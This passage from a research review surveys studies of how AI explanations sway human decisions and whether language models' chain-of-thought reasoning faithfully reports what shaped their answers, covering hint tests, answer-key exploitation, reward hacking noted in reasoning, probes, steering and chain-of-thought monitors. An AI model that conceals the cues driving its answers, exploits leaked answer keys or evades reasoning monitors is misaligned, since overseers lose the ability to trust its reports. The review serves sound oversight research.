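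These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for text runs from about 2 to 22. The figure of 6.5 also applies only to people with no experience of AI, and the same statistical model gives about 1.8 for people with experience. A more serious problem is that the researchers first tested the suggestion alone and the highlighting, using suggestions they had chosen themselves, and later tested the bar charts and text on new participants with a real model. The displays that changed more minds therefore came with a different AI, which may explain some of the difference.

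Spillner and colleagues changed their planned analysis after seeing how little attention many participants paid to the explanations. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. One of the later explanations included a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. However, all of them had already reached the AI's answer for that student, so they had little reason to read on. Participants generally spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them.

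The explanations did little to help people tell good advice from bad. Overall, participants switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Among people with no AI experience who saw text, the figures were 77% and 73%.

### Medical students choosing a drug

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 257 medical students in Wuhan made 3,855 decisions. Each of the 15 questions described a patient and listed five drugs. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be the right one, which gave a finer measure than a single choice. They then read advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. They earned more for putting points on the right drug. The researchers randomly chose which students would see the AI's medical reasoning as well as its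 recommendation.

When the AI was right, students finished with an average of 87.4% on the right drug without the reasoning and 93.7% with it. When the AI was wrong, they finished with 14.3% without it and 9.4% with it. The AI was right 73% of the time, so the explanations raised the overall average by about 3.3 points.

Khanna and colleagues call these percentages accuracy, but a student who moves from 87% to 94% on the same drug has become more confident without changing the prescription. The effects look quite different when the results are split by the student's first choice:

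| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Final percentage on the right drug, advice alone | Final percentage on the right drug, advice with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The reasoning made almost no difference when the student and the AI were both right. Its largest effects, about 14 points, came when only one of them was right. Shifts that large probably include many changed prescriptions.

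Khanna and colleagues explain the results with a version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a student gives the recommended drug a probability *p* before seeing the advice, and the AI is right with probability *a*. If the AI is equally likely to pick any of the four other drugs when it is wrong, the student's new probability should be

*wpa* / (*wpa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) / 4),

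with *w* equal to 1. The researchers propose that a persuasive explanation makes *w* larger, whether or not the recommendation is correct.

Suppose an explanation doubles the weight, so that *w* is 2, and *a* is 0.73. A student who already gave the recommended drug 90% would reach 99.0% without the explanation and 99.5% with it. A student who gave it only 10% would reach 55% without the explanation and 71% with it. The explanation therefore has a much larger effect on someone who disagrees with the AI.

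### Skin photographs and hospital scans

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared lay people with doctors. The 623 lay participants judged whether each of 12 photographs of moles showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and its confidence level. Some also saw a heat map, similar photographs or an explanation written by a language model. The AI's prediction was right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two.

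With the prediction alone, participants' accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on photographs the AI got right and fell by 14.6 points on those it got wrong. With a written explanation as well, the rise was 13.4 points and the fall was 21.1. The written explanation still gave the largest overall improvement, because the AI was right so often. If these effects stayed the same, adding the explanation would lower participants' overall accuracy once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

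The study also included 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever display they saw, and Xu and colleagues conclude that their expertise protected them. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Some may also have swapped one wrong diagnosis for another, which would not change their accuracy.

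The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they answered correctly only when the AI was right. This comparison is fairer because the task was the same, but the label would also fit someone who ignored the AI and got the same photographs wrong.

Zewe reports in an MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. That was true on average, but the eight-point gap between the prediction alone and the written explanation could easily be due to chance.

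*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which specialists benefited from an AI's reasoning. Each of 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

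Some of that 7.2-point advantage may have come from better advice, since the step-by-step version was right in 16 of the 20 cases and the brief version in 15. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this. But in the cases where every version was right or every version was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy was 94% with the step-by-step reasoning and 90% with the brief advice, which was not a significant difference.

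Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Their figures offer little support for this, because radiologists adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with brief advice. With the list of five diagnoses, they adopted a wrong first diagnosis at least 63% of the time.

### Screening ideas and job applicants

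Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied decisions with no clearly right answer. In their field experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage ideas, making 3,002 decisions to accept or reject. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with written rationales. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to decide as it recommended. The rationales increased agreement further, especially with recommendations to reject, but did not improve the decisions.

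In the 2025 version, both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. A newer version compares the decisions with those of an independent expert panel. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations alone improved decisions by this standard, but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who saw rationales rejected more ideas that the panel would have accepted. The panel could have been wrong about some of those ideas, since its members were also predicting which would succeed.

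An overseer often knows something the AI does not, such as how an applicant came across in an interview. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning. They had 752 people play hiring managers. For the first 20 résumés, the participants and the AI both saw ratings of an applicant's education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating of personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI could not see it. For each résumé, participants decided alone before they saw the AI's recommendation. Depending on the participant's group, the recommendation came with no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning.

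| AI reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI when they had the extra rating | Accuracy gain from the first 20 résumés to the next 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants who saw the reasoning trusted the AI more, as measured by agreement, and gained less from information only they had. They still used this information, though. Agreement with the AI fell in every group once participants had the extra rating, by about 9 points with reasoning and 11.5 points without.

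The last column may exaggerate the harm. On the first 20 résumés, the AI was more accurate than the participants, so those who saw its reasoning and followed it more often did slightly better, which left them less room to improve on the next 20.

### Placebo explanations

Comparing advice with and without an explanation does not show whether people respond to the explanation's content or merely to its presence. Drug trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. A placebo explanation looks like a reason but gives no information about the case, for example "the model recommends refusing this loan because its analysis of the application favors refusal".

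To separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation, an experimenter needs three groups: one with advice alone, one with a placebo explanation and one with a real explanation. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer 30% of the time with advice alone, 40% with the placebo and 42% with the real explanation. Seeing any explanation would then account for 10 of the 12 extra points, and the content for only 2. If the placebo figure were 31%, the content would account for 11 of the 12.

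The placebo should match the real explanation in length and layout, so that the two differ only in content. It also has to be believable, because people who notice that an explanation is empty may trust the AI less than if they had seen no explanation. That would make the content of the real explanation seem more important than it is.

The experiments described here had no such control group, but two of their results suggest that the presence of an explanation matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues found that short reasoning, which contained only the first of three lines of argument, had about the same effect on agreement as long reasoning. In the dermatology study, lay people's preference for written explanations over heat maps and similar photographs was most noticeable when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. However, even the short and poor explanations had some content.

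Other evidence suggests that readers respond to the content of an explanation. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with an AI's help. They did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained a lot of incorrect information. When the AI was wrong, correct statements in its explanation misled them into agreeing with the AI.

### Why the results differ

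The best-supported reason is whether the person already agrees with the AI. In the drug study, the reasoning had large effects only when exactly one of the student and the AI was right. In the hiring experiment, it raised agreement by one or two percentage points when agreement was already 88.7%, and by about four when agreement started at 77.3%. When people already follow nearly all the advice, an explanation can change few decisions. Averaging over all cases can also make a large effect look small. If an explanation changes 10% of decisions when people disagree with the AI, and they disagree 30% of the time, the overall change is only three percentage points.

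A weakness of this evidence is that people disagree more on some questions than on others. Students who started with the wrong drug may have been facing harder questions, which may have made them more willing to take advice. Experimenters could control for this by randomizing whether the AI agrees with each person's first answer.

Expertise probably matters too, but it explains less. The medical students in the dermatology study relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, and Spillner and colleagues found that text had less influence on people who had experience with AI. But the radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience, and the form of the advice still affected their diagnoses. Medical expertise also differs from experience with AI, and a study that varies one provides little evidence about the other.

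The results give little support to the idea that yes-or-no decisions hide the effects of explanations. A finer scale did reveal small changes when the medical students divided points among drugs. But explanations had no detectable effect on the doses that the intensive care doctors chose on a continuous scale, and they did change yes-or-no decisions about moles and job applicants.

Written text seems more persuasive than other displays, at least for lay people. The dermatology study is the best evidence because it assigned displays at random. When the AI was wrong, a written explanation reduced lay people's accuracy significantly more than a prediction with a confidence figure did. *Fool Me Once* also found that written explanations led to overreliance. Length alone does not explain this effect, because the radiologists followed mistakes far more often when shown a list of five diagnoses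 than when shown step-by-step reasoning, although the list was only slightly longer.

Showing advice as percentages may make people more cautious. Half of the medical students saw the AI's advice this way, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong and gave no reasoning, these students finished with 18.2% on the right drug, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single recommendation. Reasoning lowered the figures to 11.6% and 7.3%. The difference between those two drops is well within chance, though Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages make explanations more harmful. Even with reasoning, the students who saw percentages did no worse than those who saw a single recommendation without reasoning.

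SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes another comparison, by Ruth Cohen and colleagues. People caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. Cohen and colleagues first presented their results as a "persuasion paradox". They later revised the paper to report that the differences among their four conditions fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and that no single form of support works best for every task.

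Sample size may also account for some of the disagreement between studies. Reasoning changed agreement by only about four points in the hiring experiment, which had roughly 250 people in each group making 20 decisions with the extra rating. An experiment with a few dozen people making a handful of decisions each would usually miss an effect that small.

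## Language models that leave the deciding cue out of their reasoning

In the experiments with AI advice, a model supplied the reasons and a person made the decision. A language model can do both, and it is easier to study than a person in one respect, because researchers can ask it the same question a hundred times, change one detail and ask again without the earlier version affecting its answers.

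### Two tests from 2023

Miles Turpin and colleagues set the pattern for much of this research in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they gave models a new multiple-choice question after several solved ones, whose options they had reordered so that the right answer was always "A". This made models more likely to answer "A" even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. Similarly, in the stockings study, position affected shoppers' choices and none of them mentioned it. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* disputes some of the conclusions others have drawn from the test, but accepts that it rules out the simplest picture of a model's reasoning, in which the question affects the answer only through the written text.

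The other test looked for stereotypes. Turpin and colleagues gave models a short story about two people, with weak evidence about which of them had done something, and then switched the evidence from one person to the other. A model that relied on the evidence would change its answer, while one that relied on a stereotype could name the same person both times and cite different evidence.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example about two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was 54, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was 26, enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. The researchers repeatedly asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which candidate was more qualified. In one version A was a man and B a woman, and in the other they swapped the genders and changed nothing else.

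| Version of the question | Chose the woman | Explanations citing traits or skills | Explanations citing age | Explanations citing gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman is 26 | 74% | 85% | 62% | 0% |
| The woman is 54 | 70% | 83% | 72% | 0% |

When the woman was the younger candidate, a model justified choosing her by noting that only she had problem-solving skills. When she was the older one, a model said that her age and experience might give her an advantage. If the outcome measured is whether the model chose the woman, the decisions barely changed while the reasons changed to suit her, which is a reasons-only shift. The men who chose a construction manager similarly changed how they used education and experience to justify their choice. If the outcome measured is whether the model chose the 26-year-old, however, the rate fell from 74% to 30% because of a factor that no explanation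 mentioned.

The woman did about equally well with either profile, so the details cited in the explanations seem to have mattered little. They may still have had some influence, because age could have helped one candidate about as much as problem-solving skills helped the other. The researchers picked this item to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how common it is.

To measure faithfulness more broadly, Matton and colleagues used a second model to change one detail at a time in many questions. They defined faithfulness as the correlation between how much changing a detail affected the answers and how often the explanations cited that detail. On medical questions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave misleading explanations of which evidence had influenced their answers.

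### The hint test

Many later studies use a simpler version of the "always A" test, in which a hint in the prompt suggests an answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose reasoning anyone can read. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then answered each question six more times, each time with a different hint pointing to the same wrong option.

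Suppose a model first answers C. Young then adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and the model answers B. Young kept only cases like this one, in which the answer moved to the hinted option. A judge, itself a language model, then read the reasoning and decided whether it credited the hint. The score is

faithfulness rate = cases in which the answer moved and the reasoning credits the hint / all cases in which the answer moved.

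The score covers only cases in which the model changed its answer, so it does not measure how easily hints sway a model. Qwen3.5-27B switched to the hinted answer in 44.6% of its runs and MiniMax-M2.5 in 20.2%, but their scores were similar, at 68.3% and 73.1%.

Young's study extends work at Anthropic by Yanda Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When they trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

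The open-weight models did better overall. Their reasoning credited the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. In both families where Young could compare an older model with a newer one, the newer one scored higher.

When a hint changes a model's answer but the model's reasoning omits it, this is a decision-only shift, the reverse of the pattern in the stereotype test. Readers can detect either problem only by comparing the model's rationale with its response to a slightly different prompt.

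### What counts as a mention

The rates depend heavily on how one judges whether the reasoning credits a hint. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases. Searching for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave an overall rate of 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also reviewed the cases without such a phrase. The 69.7% figure came from the third method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 read every case and judged whether the answer depended on the hint.

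| Hint | Answers that moved to it | Rate with phrase search and panel | Rate with Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favors this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

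The two methods disagree most about whether the reasoning credited the professor. The phrase search and panel found that it did in 883 cases where Sonnet found that it did not, and the reverse happened in only two cases. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.06, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

The likely explanation is that reasoning can mention the professor's view and then argue for the same option on other grounds. The mention is enough for an overseer who only wants to know that the prompt contained a hint, but one who wants to know what produced the answer should prefer Sonnet's stricter standard. In all these cases the answer had moved to the professor's option, so a model that claims to have reached it independently is probably leaving something out. But Young did not check any of the scores against human judgments, so Sonnet may also have misapplied its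 standard.

The method also affects which models look trustworthy. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the phrase search and panel but seventh with Sonnet. *Lie to Me* describes the models' relative rankings as stable across the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with that change. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in the Anthropic study, scored 74.8% with Sonnet and 94.8% with the phrase search and panel. Some of the difference between the studies comes from Young's more explicit hints, and the model itself may also have changed.

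Some apparent omissions may be false alarms, since a model can change its answer for no particular reason. Young's sixth hint gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It contained no text and only moved the target option to the top of the list, and 186 of 5,976 answers (3%) changed to the target. If 3% of answers would have changed to the target anyway under every hint, those changes would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in which the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer, but only about 6% of the cases with the answer key. Reasoning that leaves out a hint is not inaccurate if the hint had no effect, so this may explain part of the difference between those two hints.

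### Thinking text and final answers

A reasoning model produces two texts, the chain of thought and a final answer that usually includes a short explanation. Many users read only the final answer. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for keywords related to the hint in 10,506 cases from the same experiment.

The chain of thought and the final answer both contained a keyword in 32.4% of cases. Only the chain of thought did in 55.4%, only the final answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. The models differed widely. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the chains of thought contained a keyword, but none of the 819 final answers did. Qwen3.5-27B usually had a keyword in both.

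The professor hint, which scored poorly with Sonnet, was the one that models most often mentioned in both the chain of thought and the final answer (58.8% of cases). They mentioned the answer key in both much less often. In 62.7% of answer-key cases, the keyword appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final answer, so a user would see an argument for the answer and no sign that the model had used a stolen key.

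Keywords are a crude measure because some of those on Young's list, such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", could easily appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with the hint. A chain of thought is also usually much longer than a final answer, so a keyword has more chances to appear in it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young says that models "systematically suppress" their acknowledgment of hints in the final answer. That wording suggests concealment, but a final answer normally summarizes the case for an option, and nobody had asked the models what had influenced them. As with the loan form, a reader may mistake a justification for an account of how the decision was made. Whether or not the models were concealing anything, an auditor who has only the final answers will miss most of the evidence that a hint played a part.

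### What an omission means

Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still be accurate about other things. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model carries out so many calculations in parallel that any readable account has to omit most of them.

To test this idea, they sampled many responses from three small models and calculated the chance that at least one response in a set would mention the hint. With sets of 16, this chance reached about 90% for Gemma 3 4B when the hint came from a professor, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, larger sets made little difference.

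Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the models' reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of responses whenever a mention is possible. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, a set of 16 would contain a mention 89% of the time. An overseer normally reads one response, and would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

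Their other main experiment is more persuasive. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that did not mention the hint, and attached it to the original question without the hint. The reasoning alone made the model more likely to give the hinted answer, so part of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning. Adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning usually raised the probability of the hinted answer too, so the hint also influenced the answer in a way that did not depend on the reasoning.

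*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how a hint can sway some of the many small choices involved in reasoning while every step still sounds plausible. The male evaluators who came to value experience more while reading a woman's résumé may have been nudged in a similar way. An auditor who read the evaluators' reasons, or the model's, would not see what had influenced them.

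The 2026 version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* adds reasoning models and narrows its conclusion to the claim that the absence of hint words does not by itself prove that reasoning is unfaithful. The evidence supports that claim, but it does not show that the reasoning gives an overseer enough information.

### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

Models may also leave out hints because the hints are trivial to use. A model that reads "the answer is B" has little need to write the hint down. If a model needs written steps to use a hint, its reasoning should be more likely to reveal that it used the hint.

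Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why some tasks require written steps. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed series of layers. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and an earlier layer can use a later layer's result only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. People may not be able to understand what the model writes, but models learn from human language and tend to use words in the ordinary way.

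METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested whether models' reasoning shows their use of a hint more clearly when the hint is harder to use. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave two Claude models and one Qwen model math problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a hint to the answer. If a model then got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the hint.

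The problems had no answer options, which avoided a flaw in an earlier Anthropic test whose hints gave the correct answer. METR had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of multiple-choice questions twice without a hint. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the prompt had included a hint, these lucky changes would have looked like the model using the hint without acknowledging it.

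METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002. To measure a clue's difficulty, METR asked each model to decode it without writing anything first. All three clue types that METR copied from the Anthropic test were trivial by this measure.

METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepts reasoning that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning fails the strict test because it misstates where the numbers came from, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

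The models were unreliable under the strict definition even with difficult clues, but under the relaxed one they almost never failed when they needed written reasoning to decode the clue. METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 such runs. The headline result therefore depends on accepting a calculation even if the model doesn't honestly state its source. That is reasonable for an overseer who wants to catch a model working something out, but less so for one who wants to know why the model made its decision.

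METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the solver had used one. The judge caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and about 99% even when the clue was trivial, although the solver often hadn't mentioned it. The judge also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

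These success rates may be too optimistic. The detector may have partly learned to recognize a model that was struggling, because the models could not solve the problems in the runs with clues but could sometimes solve those in the runs without clues. METR also had to tell the models firmly to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges both problems.

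METR also says that its reassurance does not cover simple behavior, such as considering a protected characteristic when reviewing a résumé. The nursing example falls in that category, as does a loan decision that depends on the applicant's postcode, which a model could make without working anything out in writing.

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot and Hao repeated a related Google DeepMind experiment with 11 models from six families. They used 60 questions that each model could often answer without help. When given a simple hint, every model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it gave that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the summary may have left out some mentions of the hint. With a hint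 that required arithmetic, the difference was at most 5 points for any model. When models followed this hint, they wrote out the calculation.

Dhoot and Hao point out that the models may have ignored the harder hints because they could not decode them silently, or because they were less inclined to cheat once they had to reason about it. A further experiment suggests that models mention hints only partly because they need to write out the decoding. Dhoot and Hao measured how much written reasoning helped each model decode five kinds of hint, and found little or no relation between that benefit and how often the model followed a hint without mentioning it. Models often wrote out steps they could have done silently.

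Korbak and colleagues distinguish models' need to reason in writing from their tendency to do so. The tendency is a weaker basis for oversight because training could remove it. The need depends on the model as well as the task. In Dhoot and Hao's tests, most models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

### Monitoring as an imperfect safeguard

Even unfaithful reasoning can help an overseer catch some misconduct. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers use automated monitors to read chains of thought and flag suspicious ones. For example, models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. A monitor that detects such a sentence can block the action or send it for review, even without a complete account of how the model reached its decision.

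A monitor that reads a model's reasoning provides much weaker evidence when it flags nothing than when it flags something. A model may do the incriminating part of its reasoning without writing it down, and some harmful actions require little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore propose monitoring as an addition to other safeguards. They also warn that developers could lose the ability to monitor reasoning by rewarding models for reasoning that looks good, by training them so heavily on results that their written reasoning becomes unreadable, or by adopting designs that reason without words.

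*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that recent models are increasingly able to work without written reasoning, which already casts doubt on the future of monitoring. It also reports a training method that made chains of thought more useful to monitors, whether or not the models' reasoning had become less informative. The method also improved faithfulness. It is not yet clear how well these gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

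## Answers settled before the written reasoning begins

A language model writes its reasoning before its answer, but it might have given the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote. Researchers use hint tests to look for influences on the answer that the reasoning leaves out. They have also asked how much the reasoning could change without changing the answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran early tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. For each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, they collected 100 samples of reasoning, averaging about four sentences each. They cut each sample off before the first sentence, after the first, after the second and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the answer stays the same however early the cut comes, the missing sentences did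 not affect it.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The last column is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning. Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra. Accuracy is a poor guide to how often reasoning changes answers. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point but changed many answers, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

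In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. One problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose the option 4.67%, although the right answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer. Mistakes changed the most answers on largely the same tasks as cutting the reasoning short did.

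Two further tests checked whether the reasoning helped in ways unrelated to its content. Rewording it left accuracy about the same, so the model was probably not encoding useful information in its choice of words. Replacing it with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so the extra computation alone was not helping. This last result is out of date. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) studied models trained to use such filler, and *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could use it without special training. Filler raised its score on math problems from 45% to 51% when it had to answer without reasoning.

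Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. They suspected that the larger model could often answer confidently without reasoning. They inferred this from the models' answers because they could not see what happened inside either model.

### Reading the answer from a model's activations

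A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built probes for five small models that answered four kinds of yes-or-no question. They took the activations just after the prompt "Let's think step by step", before the model had written any reasoning. Using 500 questions, they averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" answer and subtracted the average of those that preceded a "no". The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measured how closely the activations for each of 500 new questions pointed that way.

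Cox and colleagues report the probe's performance as an AUC. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model will answer "yes" than to a random one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for one of the models, Gemma 2 9B:

| Question | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC | Answers that changed when dots replaced the reasoning |
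|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% |
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% |

The AUC was above 0.98 for all five models on the first two kinds of question. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on the logic questions, where reasoning generally helped most. So the answer was easier to predict in advance on the kinds of question where reasoning generally helped less.

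The sports questions show that an answer can be predictable without being settled. The probe was very good at predicting Gemma's answers, but more than half of the 50 answers tested changed when the reasoning was skipped. This was the most extreme result; in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. Some of Gemma's changes may have come from a mismatch with the worked examples in its prompt, which still included reasoning.

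A probe may also detect a feature of the question instead of a decision. One anachronism question described a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. If the model's activations encoded that the phone was out of place, the probe could predict the model's answer even if the model had not yet used that information to choose one.

Cox and colleagues therefore tested whether the direction affected the answer. While the model wrote, they repeatedly added a multiple of the direction to its activations, a technique called steering. This often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than adding a random direction of the same length. In one case, the model had correctly answered a question about the footballer Lionel Messi. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and gave the wrong answer.

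A language model classified the reasoning behind a sample of 200 such reversed answers. By its count, 47 invented at least one fact and drew a conclusion that followed from it. Another 40 stated only true premises but reached a conclusion that did not follow. Both faults appeared in 108, and neither appeared in five. When the model classified the same 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

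Cox and colleagues argue that well-chosen false facts show a model still reasoning competently towards a given answer. This fits the Messi example, but the largest group of cases had both faults, as one would expect if steering had simply damaged the model's reasoning. This group also became relatively more common as the steering got stronger. The 40 cases with true premises are ambiguous too because, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge, the steering continued while the model wrote its answer and may have directly changed its choice of "yes" or "no".

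Other experiments indicate that these directions affect answers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing an answer's direction from the activations changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases in one setting and up to 23% in another.

The evidence is more mixed for reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. When Cox and colleagues tried their method on one, GPT-OSS-20B, the probe did well only on anachronisms and steering had a negligible effect. But in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a reasoning model would use an outside tool before the model wrote anything. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model's reasoning often justified the new decision.

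### Reasoning that continues after the answer is stable

A model may also settle on an answer partway through and keep writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, at each point in their reasoning. They applied a probe to the activations so far, made the model answer immediately, and had a separate monitor read the text and report which answer the model had reached, if any. They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing without revealing it.

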